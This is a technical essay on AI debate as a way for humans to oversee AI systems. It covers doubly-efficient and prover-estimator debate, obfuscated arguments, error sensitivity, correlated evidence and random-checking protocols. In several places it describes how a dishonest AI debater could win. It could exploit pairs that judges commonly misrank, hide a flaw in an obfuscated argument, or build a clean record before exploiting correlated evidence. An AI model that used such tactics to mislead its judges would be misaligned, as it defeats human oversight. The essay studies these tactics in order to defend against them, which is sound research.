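Even the smaller polls require too many answers for short arguments. Carrying out a plan once with real people gives the right answer more than two thirds of the time, so a 33,000-answer poll saves effort only if carrying out the plan takes more than 33,000 answers. K looked small enough in the nine-person version of the code change, but the poll would take over 600,000 answers, while asking nine people about every step takes 900.

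Those numbers apply to a debate that B stops. If A's predictions are accurate, an honest B will usually let the debate finish, and the judge will need no human answers. After training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would stop using human answers and trust A's output unless B objects. The average number of human answers could therefore be far below the worst case, depending on how often debaters stop each other during training.

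### What the debaters have to know

Only A states probabilities in this design, and it must state one for every step. To be sure of the guarantee, an honest A must predict, to within 1/(8D), the share of people who would say yes. With K = 1 and D = 150, that is about a twelfth of a percentage point. In the proof, A reaches this accuracy by simulating human answers, about 40 million for each step of a 100-step plan. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may assume that AI systems know more about human judgment than they do, and they leave open whether an approximate version would be enough.

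The judge does not have to trust A's predictions, because B can win by exposing an error large enough for the poll to detect. Smaller errors go unpunished, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that this margin leaves debaters some freedom in what they report even when the verdict is right.

The guarantee also requires one of the two debaters to play honestly, because a B that never stops the debate would let any false prediction through. *How to Avoid Debate*, a study of protocols with a single AI system, objects that debate assumes this and also assumes that the two debaters are equally able. The objection about ability does not apply to doubly-efficient debate, whose honest strategy works even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

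The sampling arithmetic assumes that people answer independently. Raters who trained together or follow the same guidelines may make the same mistakes, and even a slight tendency to agree makes a large poll much less informative. If the correlation between any two raters' answers is 0.01, then 1,060 answers are only as informative as about 91 independent ones, and 20 million are no more informative than 100.

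A must also be able to write out the argument in full, down to questions a person could answer. This blocks the obfuscated argument that a large composite number is prime, because A would have to write a step for each possible factor, and there are far too many. But it also rules out true conclusions that an AI system can reach only by calculations too long or opaque for people to check step by step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether a debate could handle such conclusions and still give the honest debater an efficient way to win.

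## Asking which of two claims is more likely

Judges can show how likely they think a step is to be right by saying which of two things is more likely, without giving a number. A debate can use such comparisons in three ways.

In the original 2018 game, the judge chooses the better of the two debaters. This always produces a winner, even when both debaters are far from the truth. It also doesn't help much when the debaters disagree about a number, because the judge still has to know which figure is closer.

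A judge can instead compare two subclaims and say which is more doubtful. Enough of these answers will rank all the steps in an argument. If every answer is correct, 99 comparisons are enough to find the most doubtful of the 100 steps in the code change.

The judge can also compare a subclaim with an event of known probability. For example, the judge could decide whether a step is more likely to be wrong than seven coin flips are to all come up heads. The chance of seven heads is 1 in 128, so a judge who answers yes thinks the step is less than 99.2% likely to be right. Similarly, in prover-estimator debate, one AI claims that another AI's probability is too high or too low.

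### Turning comparisons into a scale

Different judges will sometimes disagree about which of two steps is more doubtful, and one judge's answers may go round in a circle. The Bradley-Terry model, a common way to rate players from the results of their games, can still turn such answers into a scale. It gives each item a positive score s and assumes that:

P(judge chooses i over j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

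Suppose judges call step A more doubtful than step B in 75% of comparisons. The odds are 3 to 1, so A's score is three times B's. If B also beats C 75% of the time, A's score is nine times C's, and the model predicts that judges will call A more doubtful than C 90% of the time. With many steps, a computer finds the scores that best fit all the answers, so judges don't have to compare every pair.

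A score shows how reliably judges choose one item over another, which can be very different from how far apart the items' probabilities are. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, 1978) asked people which of two causes of death was more common in the United States. Of the students who took part, 99% correctly chose motor vehicle accidents over diabetes. The model would give accidents a score 99 times as high as diabetes, but accidents killed only 1.4 times as many people.

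Very high odds are also hard to measure. Suppose judges compare the same two steps many times, and a researcher wants to know whether they choose the first at odds of 99:1 or 199:1. On average, they will choose the second step once in 100 comparisons at 99:1 and once in 200 at 199:1. In 6,500 independent comparisons, that is about 65 choices of the second step at 99:1 and 33 at 199:1. If the researcher concludes 199:1 when there are fewer than 47 such choices, and 99:1 otherwise, the conclusion will be wrong less than 1% of the time, whichever odds are true. Telling even odds from 2:1 with the same accuracy takes only about 190 comparisons, although the odds differ by almost the same proportion.

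A comparison tells the researcher little if its answer was almost certain in advance. One that is equally likely to go either way yields one bit of information, while one that goes the same way 99% of the time yields 0.08 bits. If a step wins every comparison, its best-fitting score is infinite. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang, 2025) keeps scores finite by penalizing extreme ones when fitting the model, but the size of the penalty then partly determines how extreme the top score is.

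Comparing both steps with a third, moderately doubtful step would reduce the 6,500 comparisons to about 2,500 if the odds multiply as the model assumes. The odds do not always multiply this way. In the causes-of-death experiment, 80% of students thought accidents killed more people than stroke, and 81% thought stroke killed more than emphysema. The model predicts that 94% would choose accidents over emphysema, but 88% did.

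### What a ranking leaves out

Two arguments can have the same ranking of steps and very different chances of being right. In this example, the errors in the four steps are independent:

| Chance that each step is wrong | Chance that all four steps are right |
|---|---|
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 30% |
| 0.4%, 0.3%, 0.2%, 0.1% | 99% |

More detailed comparisons would not fix this. A judge who could say exactly how many times more doubtful one step is than another would give the same answers for both arguments, because the ratios are the same. Bradley-Terry scores have the same limitation, since multiplying all of them by ten changes none of the model's predictions. A ranking can show the judge where to look first, but to reach a verdict on the whole argument, the judge also needs an anchor, meaning at least one comparison with a known probability.

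One anchor can be enough if the judge applies it to the most doubtful step. Suppose the judge finds that step in the code change and decides it is less likely to be wrong than eight coin flips are to all come up heads, a 1 in 256 chance. Each of the 100 steps then has less than a 1 in 256 chance of being wrong. However the errors are related, the chance that at least one step is wrong is below 100/256, or about 39%, so the change is more than 60% likely to work.

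Eight flips work well here because the chance of all heads, 1 in 256, lies well between the two error rates the judge has to tell apart. An error is about 2.6 times as likely as eight heads if the step is 99% likely to be right, and about a quarter as likely if the step is 99.9% likely to be right. Ten flips would support a stronger conclusion, that the change is at least 90% likely to work. But the chance of ten heads is 1 in 1,024, so close to a good step's 1 in 1,000 chance of error that the judge could hardly tell whether the step passed.

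A longer argument requires a rarer reference event. The obfuscated argument that Barnes and Christiano built in seven rounds has 128 claims, each with a 1 in 128 chance of being the false one. A judge should find such a claim twice as likely to be false as eight coin flips are to all land heads, and so reject it. Two more rounds of splitting produce 512 claims, all of which should pass the same test. To catch them, the judge would need to use at least ten flips and again notice a difference of a factor of two.

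### Whether people compare better than they estimate

Lichtenstein and colleagues provide some of the most detailed evidence on how large a difference people can notice. Their main experiment used 106 pairs drawn from 41 causes of death, from appendicitis to tornadoes. The participants were 111 college students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organization. For each pair, they chose the more likely cause and said how many times more likely it was. Averaging the published results over pairs with similar true ratios gives these figures:

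| How many times more common one cause was | Correct choices, students | Correct choices, League members |
|---|---|---|
| About 1.25 | 48% | 52% |
| About 1.5 | 51% | 50% |
| About 2 | 58% | 65% |
| About 5 | 75% | 83% |
| About 10 | 73% | 81% |
| About 20 | 76% | 85% |
| About 50 | 80% | 83% |
| About 100 | 82% | 87% |
| About 1,000 or more | 91% | 95% |

When the true ratio between the two probabilities was below 1.7, people did no better than guessing. At about 10 to 1, the ratio between a 1% and a 0.1% chance of error, roughly a quarter of the answers were still wrong.

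Majority votes were much more accurate for the larger differences. Of the 68 pairs with a ratio of about 5 or more, the majority of students was right on 65, and the majority of League members on 67. But of the 22 pairs with ratios below 1.7, the student majority was right on only 8, and the League majority on 10, because many people shared the same mistaken beliefs.

Most people can make the same mistake even when one claim is much more likely than the other. Lightning killed 52 times as many people as botulism, but only 37% of students and 45% of League of Women Voters members chose it as the more likely cause of death. A dishonest debater could look for pairs like this one.

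Warning people about the likely source of their mistakes made little difference. Lichtenstein and colleagues gave another group of students some badly misjudged pairs, along with the earlier answers, and asked them to improve on those answers. Some read an explanation of how news coverage and vivid memories distort such judgments. Students who read the explanation improved on the earlier answer 54% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't.

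The experiment gives only mixed support to the idea that people compare better than they estimate. When the true ratio of deaths between two causes was below 10, ratios calculated from students' direct estimates for each cause were closer to the truth than the ratios people stated when comparing the two. When the true ratio was 10 or above, the stated ratios were closer. Both methods also produced some of the same mistakes, such as putting botulism ahead of lightning, so comparing two causes does not make up for knowledge that people lack.

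The stronger argument for comparisons is that the order people give depends less on how the question is asked than their numerical estimates do. *Judged Lethality* (Fischhoff and MacGregor, 1983) asked people how deadly various causes of death were, using four mathematically equivalent forms of the question. People put the causes in a similar order each time, fairly close to the order in public health statistics, but their absolute estimates varied enormously between forms. Individuals in the 1978 experiment were also consistent in their choices. The typical participant gave circular answers (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in only one of the 18 sets of three causes where this was possible.

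Later studies have revised a famous 1978 conclusion that people overestimate deaths from dramatic causes and underestimate deaths from undramatic ones. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalyzed the original data and several replications, and found this pattern only in the original. Pachur's data consist of direct estimates, so they do not show whether the accuracy of paired comparisons would replicate. But the finding makes it harder to predict which comparisons a judge will get wrong, since how dramatic a cause is seems to be a poor guide to these errors on its own.

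People may compare likelihoods more accurately when they are familiar with the subject. In a second experiment with the same format, students compared how common various words and occupations were. When the true ratio was above 2, they did better than the students who had compared causes of death, and they did best with words, which people see every day. An experienced programmer who has read thousands of similar functions may therefore compare steps in a code change much more accurately than the students in the first experiment compared causes of death.

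Comparisons can also help language models, which matters when a model stands in for the human judge. Shrivastava and colleagues noted that GPT-4 had given the same confidence, 0.9, for half of the questions in an earlier test. They instead showed five models from 2023 and 2024 pairs of questions with the model's own answers, and asked which one it was more confident it had answered correctly. They then turned the choices into scores with Bradley-Terry and similar methods. To test the scores, they measured how accurate each model was on the questions it was most confident about, averaged over every possible cutoff. The new scores beat directly stated confidence by an average of 3.5%. They beat a method that samples many answers by an average of 1.7%, although sampling worked slightly better for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The measure depends only on the order of the scores, so the result doesn't show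 whether a score of 0.99 means a 99% chance of being correct.

None of this evidence comes from debates. The participants compared causes of death, words, occupations and quiz answers, and no opponent chose the pairs or argued about them.

### Choosing a reference chance

*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, proposes asking whether a small risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe an early version of this idea, Judith Selvidge's 1972 proposal to mark a probability scale with familiar events. They warned that the scale should include only events that people already rank correctly, because a scale with both botulism and lightning would mislead someone who thinks botulism is deadlier.

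Coin flips avoid that problem because anyone can work out the chance of seven heads. But a judge who does the arithmetic may guess a number for the step and compare it with 1 in 128. The yes-or-no answer would then depend on the same unreliable estimate that the comparison was supposed to avoid.

The choice of references can also change the answer. In the institute's survey about human extinction, the same people gave the estimate of a few percent before they saw a list of known small probabilities and the estimate of 1 in 15 million afterward. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a follow-up in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When the researchers removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest one that remained. Karger thought they might be badly calibrated, or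 might only have meant that the risk was very low.

The survey required people to state a number, so it did not test higher-or-lower answers. Still, judges may treat the reference as a hint about the right answer, and a debater who could choose the reference might exploit this. It would be safer to fix the reference before the debate, based on the number of steps, and to ask some judges about rarer or more common events to see whether their answers change as they should.

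## Measuring how sensitive an argument is to errors in its subclaims

A judge who cannot tell 99% from 99.9% can still settle many arguments, because some conclusions hardly change when a few subclaims are wrong. Recent debate protocols use a single number, ρ, to measure how much an argument can magnify such errors, and reject arguments whose ρ is too high. For a simple aggregation rule, anyone can compute ρ from the rule and the debater's answers without asking the judge.

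The definition starts from a limit on the errors in the subclaims. Suppose that each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The decomposition is ρ-stable if the answer to the claim is then wrong with probability at most ρε, whatever the connection between the errors:

if P(answer i is wrong) ≤ ε for every subclaim i, then P(answer to the claim is wrong) ≤ ρε

With ρ = 4, a 1% chance of error in each subclaim can cause at most a 4% chance of error in the claim. Doubting a true subclaim also counts as error, so an AI that gives a true subclaim a 97% chance of being true is off by 3 percentage points, the same as an AI whose answer is wrong 3% of the time.

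### Errors that happen together

The words "whatever the connection" do a lot of work. Suppose a claim rests on nine true subclaims, and each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that the claim's answer is wrong depends on which errors coincide:

| Pattern of errors | Rule: all nine must be true | Rule: a majority must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 8.6% | 0.000001% |
| One answer wrong at a time | 9% | 0% |
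| Five answers wrong at a time | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| All nine answers wrong together | 1% | 1% |

As with the code change, errors that never overlap do the most damage when all the subclaims must be true. For a majority vote, the worst errors come in groups of exactly five, since a smaller group changes nothing and a larger one uses more errors than it needs. Under a definition that assumed independence, the majority vote would seem almost safe, though its answer could be wrong 1.8% of the time. In a debate, one of the parties may be choosing the pattern of errors. ρ is therefore based on the worst pattern for each rule, which gives 9 for "all nine" and 1.8 for the majority. K, the similar limit in doubly-efficient debate, is instead based on treating the answers as independent draws from a population.

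### Sensitive blocks

Li and colleagues build their protocol on the fact that ρ equals fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the study of how many input values a computer must read to compute or check a result. According to *On Fractional Block Sensitivity* (Kulkarni and Tal, 2016), Tal and, independently, Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan introduced this quantity and showed that it matches an older measure of checking effort up to a constant factor.

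A sensitive block is a set of subclaims whose answers, if they all changed at once, would change the answer to the claim. Suppose a judge would accept a statistical assumption if a majority of 99 published papers were correct and supported it, and a debater says that 66 of them pass this test. A majority is 50, so the judge would still accept the assumption if 16 of the 66 turned out to fail, but not if 17 did. The subclaims about any 17 of those 66 papers therefore form a sensitive block.

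One way to measure the argument's weakness is to count the separate ways of overturning it. Three blocks of 17 fit into 66 papers without overlapping, with 15 papers left over, so the ordinary block sensitivity is 3. The fractional version lets the blocks overlap. Give each subclaim a budget of one unit of doubt. Then give each sensitive block a weight, and charge that weight to the budget of every subclaim in the block. ρ is the largest total weight that the budgets can pay for. In symbols, with w_B as the weight of block B:

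maximize the sum of all w_B, where every w_B ≥ 0 and, for each subclaim, the weights of the blocks that contain it add up to at most 1

This is a linear program, a standard type of problem in which a computer finds the best value of a sum under limits that are also sums. For the 66 papers, we can easily solve it by hand by arranging them in a circle and giving a weight of 1/17 to every run of 17 consecutive papers. Each paper belongs to 17 of the 66 runs, which exactly uses up its budget. The total weight is 66/17, or about 3.9.

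Multiplying the weights by ε turns them into probabilities. If ε is 1%, each run has a 0.059% chance of being the set of papers that are wrong. Each paper is then wrong 1% of the time, and the conclusion is wrong 3.9% of the time. This is why the largest total weight equals the largest magnification of errors.

To show that no other pattern is worse, one can solve a companion problem, called the dual. It gives each subclaim i a weight t_i, and asks how little total weight is enough to put at least one unit into every sensitive block:

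minimize the sum of all t_i, where every t_i ≥ 0 and the weights of the subclaims in each sensitive block add up to at least 1

A weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 papers is enough, because every sensitive block contains at least 17 of them. The other 33 papers need no weight, so the total is again 66/17. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the two problems as packing blocks and hitting blocks. Because they are duals, their optimal values are always equal. A checker can also use the dual weights to decide how to divide its attention among the subclaims.

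### From two thirds to a bare majority

For the same 99 papers, ρ varies widely with how many pass and how many the rule requires to pass. If the rule requires a majority and only 50 pass, an error in any one of those 50 overturns the result, so each is a sensitive block and ρ is 50. If the rule requires all 99 to pass, ρ is 99.

| Rule | Papers that pass, according to the debater | Wrong papers needed to overturn the claim | ρ | Largest error per paper that keeps the claim at least 90% reliable |
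|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 5.1% |
| Majority | 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 2.6% |
| Majority | 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 1.1% |
| Majority | 51 | 2 | 25.5 | 0.39% |
| Majority | 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.20% |
| All must pass | 99 | 1 | 99 | 0.10% |

The last column relates ρ to how accurate human judgments must be. With 66 papers in favor, the conclusion is still fairly safe if the assessment of each paper is wrong 2% of the time. With "all must pass", the assessments have to be right 99.9% of the time, a level of precision people can rarely provide.

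ρ depends on the answer as well as the rule. Suppose all 99 papers must pass and exactly one of them fails. The only way to reverse the verdict is to be wrong about that paper, so ρ is 1. In the same way, a debater who shows that a code change is broken by pointing to one bug has a very stable argument, while the debater who defends a working change has a fragile one.

Subclaims can also matter unequally. Suppose a drug counts as effective if its main trial was sound and at least five of nine smaller trials agree, and that all ten subclaims are true. The main trial alone is a sensitive block, as is any set of five smaller trials. ρ is 1 + 9/5, or 2.8, and the dual weights are 1 for the main trial and 0.2 for each of the others. *How to Avoid Debate* uses a simpler condition called robustness, which requires the result to stay the same as long as no more than a certain fraction of the answers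 is wrong. The drug argument fails this test for any fraction that permits even one error, because an error about the main trial can overturn the result. Li and colleagues note that robustness amounts to giving every answer equal weight. Their measure is more permissive because it allows an argument to have a weak point if a checker knows where to look.

### Sensitivity over several levels

Errors grow again at each level of the decomposition. If each of the 99 papers' verdicts is itself a majority vote over 99 smaller checks, with the same 66 to 33 split, an error rate of 0.1% at the bottom could become 0.39% in the middle and 1.5% at the top. After d levels, the largest possible magnification is ρ^d, which is about 15 here even though the tree has 9,801 leaves.

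For the code change, splitting the work into levels doesn't reduce the sensitivity. All ten functions must be right, and so must all ten steps in each, so ρ is 10 at both levels and ρ² is 100, the same as for a flat list of 100 steps. Li and colleagues proved that if ρ is at least some value at every step, the sensitivity of the whole tree is at least that value to the power d, provided every leaf is a different question. This condition is needed because if all the leaves were the same question, there would be only one answer to get wrong.

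A limit on each step can therefore be weaker than it looks. In the obfuscated argument that Barnes and Christiano built from fifty-fifty statements, every claim rests on two subclaims that must both be true. ρ is only 2 at each step, lower than for the 66 papers, but over seven rounds it compounds to 2^7 = 128, so tiny errors at the leaves can overturn the conclusion. Preventing this requires limiting depth as well, or doing enough checking to cover ρ^d.

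### The 2025 definition and its correction

In the first version of the prover-estimator paper, from June 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras imposed the stricter requirement that ρ be below 1, so that errors would shrink at every step. Their main theorem used ρ = 1/2. In their summary of the paper, Brown-Cohen and Irving described an argument in which someone who is 90% confident in each subclaim should be about 95% confident in the claim.

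They expected such arguments to come from independent evidence. The paper's Theorem 8.3 assumes that a debater can replace each question for the judge with several others that bear on the same point, and that each answer is almost certain to be right, whatever the answers to the rest. A majority vote among the answers would then be more reliable than any single answer. John von Neumann used the same idea in 1956 to design reliable computers from unreliable parts. The votes have to be repeated at every level, so the evidence needed for each original question grows exponentially with depth. With five pieces of evidence per vote and three levels of voting, each original question would need 125 pieces.

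Suppose a claim depends on ten subclaims all being true, and the debater supports each subclaim with five pieces of evidence, each wrong 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, a majority vote of the five pieces is wrong about once in 100,000 cases. The conclusion about the whole claim is then wrong about once in 10,000 cases, a hundredth of the error rate of a single piece of evidence.

This depended on how the paper defined a small error. The definition bounded conditional probabilities, meaning that each answer's chance of being wrong had to stay below ε however the earlier answers had come out. That excludes the dangerous case, in which one wrong answer makes the next more likely to be wrong, but the protocol itself does not prevent an AI from stating probabilities that go wrong together. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who later joined as co-authors, found that the definition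 had led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues fixes the error by bounding marginal probabilities instead, meaning each answer's overall chance of being wrong, averaged over all possible outcomes for the others.

Theorem 8.3 no longer holds after this change. If all the evidence is wrong together 1% of the time, the votes are also wrong 1% of the time, however many pieces there are. For the same reason, ρ can never be below 1 for any claim whose answer could change. In the example with ten subclaims, voting makes the worst case worse, raising ρ from 10 to 16.7. Three wrong pieces of evidence can overturn a vote of five, so each vote can be wrong 5/3 as often as a single piece. The 2026 version drops the theorem and its condition on the supporting evidence.

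The correction lets the judge rely on ρ without first certifying that any evidence is independent, but it leaves honest debaters without a general method for making a fragile argument stable. They have to find at least one argument that already tolerates errors, though other arguments for the same claim can be fragile.

### When pieces of evidence share their errors

Debaters may still appeal to independent evidence to show that a subclaim is very likely to be true. Shared errors reduce its value, just as they make a large poll less informative. Suppose there are m pieces of evidence with the same error rate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of c, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide. The variance of the average, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is 1 + (m − 1)c times as large as it would be with unrelated errors. The m pieces are therefore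 worth only

m / (1 + (m − 1)c)

independent ones. This number never exceeds 1/c.

| Correlation c | Value of 10 pieces | Value of 100 pieces | Value of 1,000 pieces | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |

*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a post about the 2025 theorem, shows why a correlation of even 0.01 between pieces of evidence may be harmful. The pieces could share a rare blind spot, such as a flawed source they all rely on, that makes them all fail at once. Suppose each piece is wrong 10% of the time, almost always for reasons of its own, but in one case in a thousand the blind spot makes all of them wrong. The correlation is then only about 0.009. A majority of 100 independent pieces would practically never be wrong, but a majority of these pieces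 is wrong at least 0.1% of the time, however much evidence of the same kind is added.

The post uses Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can fall far from its average, to find the worst case for a given error rate and correlation. At an error rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.01, a majority vote can be wrong in about 0.56% of cases, even with unlimited evidence. If a code change has 100 steps that must all be right, and each is backed by such a vote, the chance of at least one wrong verdict could be as high as 56%.

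An auditor would have to check the pieces in pairs to detect the problem, because each piece on its own has the error rate it should have. Even with 40,000 separate pairs of answers and the truth about each, the margin of error on the correlation would be about 0.01, so a correlation of that size would be barely detectable. The post suggests estimating the correlation from many past debates with the same AI and distrusting votes when the worst case is too bad, but it notes that a patient dishonest AI could first build up a clean record.

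Brown-Cohen and Irving left open whether a person can tell if three pieces of evidence are independent. People may well recognize obvious dependence, such as two articles that report the same experiment. But distinguishing a correlation of 0.01 from zero looks at least as hard as distinguishing 99% from 99.9%, so a protocol that required it would only replace one fine-grained judgment with another.

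### Which arguments the limit excludes

Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a limit on ρ reasonable for questions that rely on fuzzy human judgment, where small errors are unavoidable. In the first version of their paper, they compared it to the common practice in scientific reviews of dropping each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes. ρ is a more demanding test because it also accounts for errors in several studies at once. For example, if 51 of 99 papers favor a conclusion, dropping any one paper still leaves a majority in favor, but ρ is 25.5.

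*How to Avoid Debate* offers some support from a setting with one AI system and no opponent. It argues that a result is not very meaningful if changing a few human answers would reverse it. It also cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method of this kind can work for every computation that consults an oracle. Roughly, if the result depends on every oracle answer, a checker has to verify them all.

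In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes objected that the 2025 protocol excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, including proofs that need every step to be correct. The original problem was to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a protocol that rejects both does not solve it. Irving agreed. Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on debate, questioned whether the result was so small an advance, since it showed that obfuscation need not let a dishonest debater win. But Pfau also gave an example where stable arguments may be hard to find. Two debaters argue about whether a textbook's proof uses a certain theorem, and they can see the proof but the judge cannot. It is unclear what would count as several independent pieces of evidence that the proof uses the theorem.

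The 2026 definition partly resolves Barnes's objection. It allows ρ to be greater than 1, so an argument with three steps that must all hold is acceptable, with ρ = 3. Long chains are still a problem because the code change needs a ρ of 100, and a limit that high would also accept an obfuscated argument with 100 steps.

A debater cannot make an argument less sensitive to errors just by choosing a more forgiving rule, because the rule also has to be correct. If the rule for the code change were that 90 of the 100 steps must be right, it would take 11 errors to overturn a perfect score, and ρ would be about 9. But a single bug can break the change, so that rule would be wrong. The better option is a different kind of evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the programmer supply tests that cover the code's behavior well, so that together they make a strong case even if no single test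 is conclusive. The judge then has to decide whether the tests cover what matters, which is harder than deciding whether a given line is correct.

A computer can check mathematical proofs and similar chains of exact steps if someone writes them in a language such as Lean, so a debate does not have to settle them. In a mixed argument, this could leave fewer steps for people to judge. If a computer verified 95 of the 100 steps in the code change, ρ would fall to 5, and a 1% chance of error in each remaining step would leave the change at least 95% likely to work. People would still have to confirm that the formal statements match what the software is meant to do. Barnes's objection still applies to long legal or historical arguments in which every step is a matter of judgment, because a computer cannot check those steps.

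## Checking a subclaim chosen at random

A debater who knows that an argument has a flaw, but not where, can still pick parts of it at random and ask the judge about them. In the simplest version, every subclaim is equally likely to be picked, so if one of q subclaims is false, the debater picks it with probability 1/q. The dishonest debater can then defend the false subclaim with q smaller ones, only one of which is false, so the chance of reaching a false leaf after d levels is 1/q^d. For a code change with a single bug, q = 10 and d = 2, this chance is 1 in 100, which is no better than picking one of the 100 steps at random.

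Debates normally save work by expanding only the step in dispute. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, explains this for an argument with two levels. If the argument has 1,000 steps and each rests on 1,000 smaller ones, the debaters would write out about 2,000 steps instead of a million. But if neither debater knows which step is wrong, the opponent has to check them all, and the saving disappears. Barnes and Christiano concluded in 2020 that people may be able to trust an argument only if random checking would find its flaws, either because the argument is small or because it stays correct unless it has many flaws. They believed that many important decisions had no such argument.

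Li and colleagues designed a protocol for robust arguments. It uses the sensitivity ρ to decide which arguments are robust enough and which subclaims to check.

### The rules

The two AI debaters are called Alice and Bob. Before they start, everyone agrees on an aggregation rule, the number of levels d and a limit ρ on sensitivity. Alice then states an answer to the main question. Each level has four steps:

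1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and labels each one true or false. Under the rule, these labels must lead to the answer that Alice is defending, or Alice loses.
2. Bob computes how sensitive the result is to errors in the labels. If the sensitivity is above ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob draws one subclaim at random. Its chance is its weight in the dual program divided by the total of all the weights.
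4. That subclaim becomes the current claim, and Alice has to defend its label.

After d levels, the judge answers the remaining question yes or no. Alice wins if the answer matches the label, and Bob wins if it doesn't.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a statistical assumption, and the rule requires a majority. The dual program gives those 66 papers equal weight, so Bob draws each with probability 1/66. Bob never checks the 33 papers that Alice says don't support the assumption, because a mistake about one of them could only strengthen her case.

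The weights matter more when some subclaims are more important than others. In the earlier example of a drug that needs a sound main trial and at least five of nine smaller trials in its favor, the main trial has a weight of 1 and each smaller trial has a weight of 0.2. Bob therefore checks the main trial about 36% of the time and each smaller trial about 7% of the time. If Alice labels all ten subclaims true and the drug does not meet the standard, then either the main trial is unsound or at least five smaller trials fail. Either way, Bob has at least about a 36% chance of drawing a false subclaim. If he chose among the ten subclaims with equal probability, he would find an unsound main trial only 10% of the time.

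Nobody in this protocol estimates how likely a subclaim is to be true. Alice gives true-or-false labels, Bob calculates the drawing probabilities from the rule and the labels, and the judge answers yes or no. A 1 in 66 chance of checking a paper doesn't measure that paper's quality.

People still have to judge whether the subclaims settle the claim. The guarantee holds only if correct labels always lead to the correct answer. Li and colleagues let the rule reject any split that people cannot easily verify, and Alice loses if she proposes one. For the 99 papers, someone has to agree that these are the relevant papers and that a majority is enough to accept the assumption. These are also yes-or-no judgments, but they can be harder than the question at the leaf.

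Bob's calculation is easy for a majority vote because symmetry gives the weights immediately. For an arbitrary rule it could be slow, because the dual program has a condition for every set of errors that would reverse the result. Even the 66 papers have about 2.5 quadrillion sets of 17, and Bob can avoid listing them only because of the symmetry. Li and colleagues assume a fairly simple rule.

### Why Bob can catch a lie without finding it

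If Alice is defending a false answer at some level and has passed both checks, at least one of her labels must be wrong, because correct labels would have led to the correct answer. Correcting all the wrong labels together would reverse the result, so they form a sensitive block.

The dual program puts a total weight of at least 1 on every sensitive block, including this one. The weights of all the subclaims add up to at most ρ, since otherwise Alice would have lost at the sensitivity check. Bob therefore has at least a 1/ρ chance of drawing a wrongly labeled subclaim, even though he doesn't know which labels are wrong.

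If Bob draws a correctly labeled subclaim, which happens with probability at most 1 − 1/ρ, Alice may escape in that run. If Bob draws a wrong one, Alice has to defend another false answer at the next level, and the same reasoning applies. The chance that Alice is still defending a false answer when the debate reaches the judge, or has already lost, is at least:

(1/ρ) × (1/ρ) × ... × (1/ρ) = ρ^(−d)

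The judge then rejects the false answer. This bound holds even if Alice adapts to everything that has happened so far, because the labels at each level are final before Bob draws.

### How many runs it takes

A single run may have only a small chance of catching a lie, but the run can be repeated, and if the judge makes no mistakes, one loss for Alice is enough to reject the claim. About 4.6 × ρ^d runs give a 99% chance of catching a lie, since ln(100) ≈ 4.6 (slightly fewer are enough when ρ^d is small).

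For the 99 papers, ρ is 66/17. With three levels of majority votes, each over 99 subclaims that also split 66 to 33, ρ^d is 58.5. Bob therefore catches a lie in at least 1 run in 59.

| Argument | Levels | ρ at each level | Minimum chance of catching a lie in one run | Runs for a 99% chance | Leaf questions in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, 66 of 99 true | 1 | 3.9 | About 1 in 4 | 16 | 99 |
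| Majority, 66 of 99 true | 2 | 3.9 | About 1 in 15 | 68 | 9,801 |
| Majority, 66 of 99 true | 3 | 3.9 | About 1 in 59 | 268 | 970,299 |
| Majority, 66 of 99 true | 4 | 3.9 | About 1 in 227 | 1,044 | 96 million |
| Majority, 50 of 99 true | 3 | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | 576,000 | 970,299 |
| Code change, all must be true | 2 | 10 | 1 in 100 | 459 | 100 |

With three levels and a 66 to 33 split, the protocol needs about 270 yes-or-no answers, while an exhaustive check needs 970,299. A fairer comparison is with an exhaustive check that stops after confirming 50 subclaims at each step. That takes 125,000 answers, still more than 400 times as many as the protocol needs.

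Checking steps at random doesn't reduce the number of checks for the code change. Random draws sometimes repeat a step, so it takes 459 of them to do what 100 systematic checks would do with certainty. Random checking also saves no work on the obfuscated argument built from fifty-fifty statements, which has 128 leaves and a ρ^d of 128.

The judge may not have to answer all 270 questions. If Bob can predict the judge's answers, he can carry out the runs with Alice, look for a leaf whose label seems wrong, and bring only that leaf to the judge. Li and colleagues point out that doubly-efficient debate also needs only one human answer, but its debaters have to work through the whole tree.

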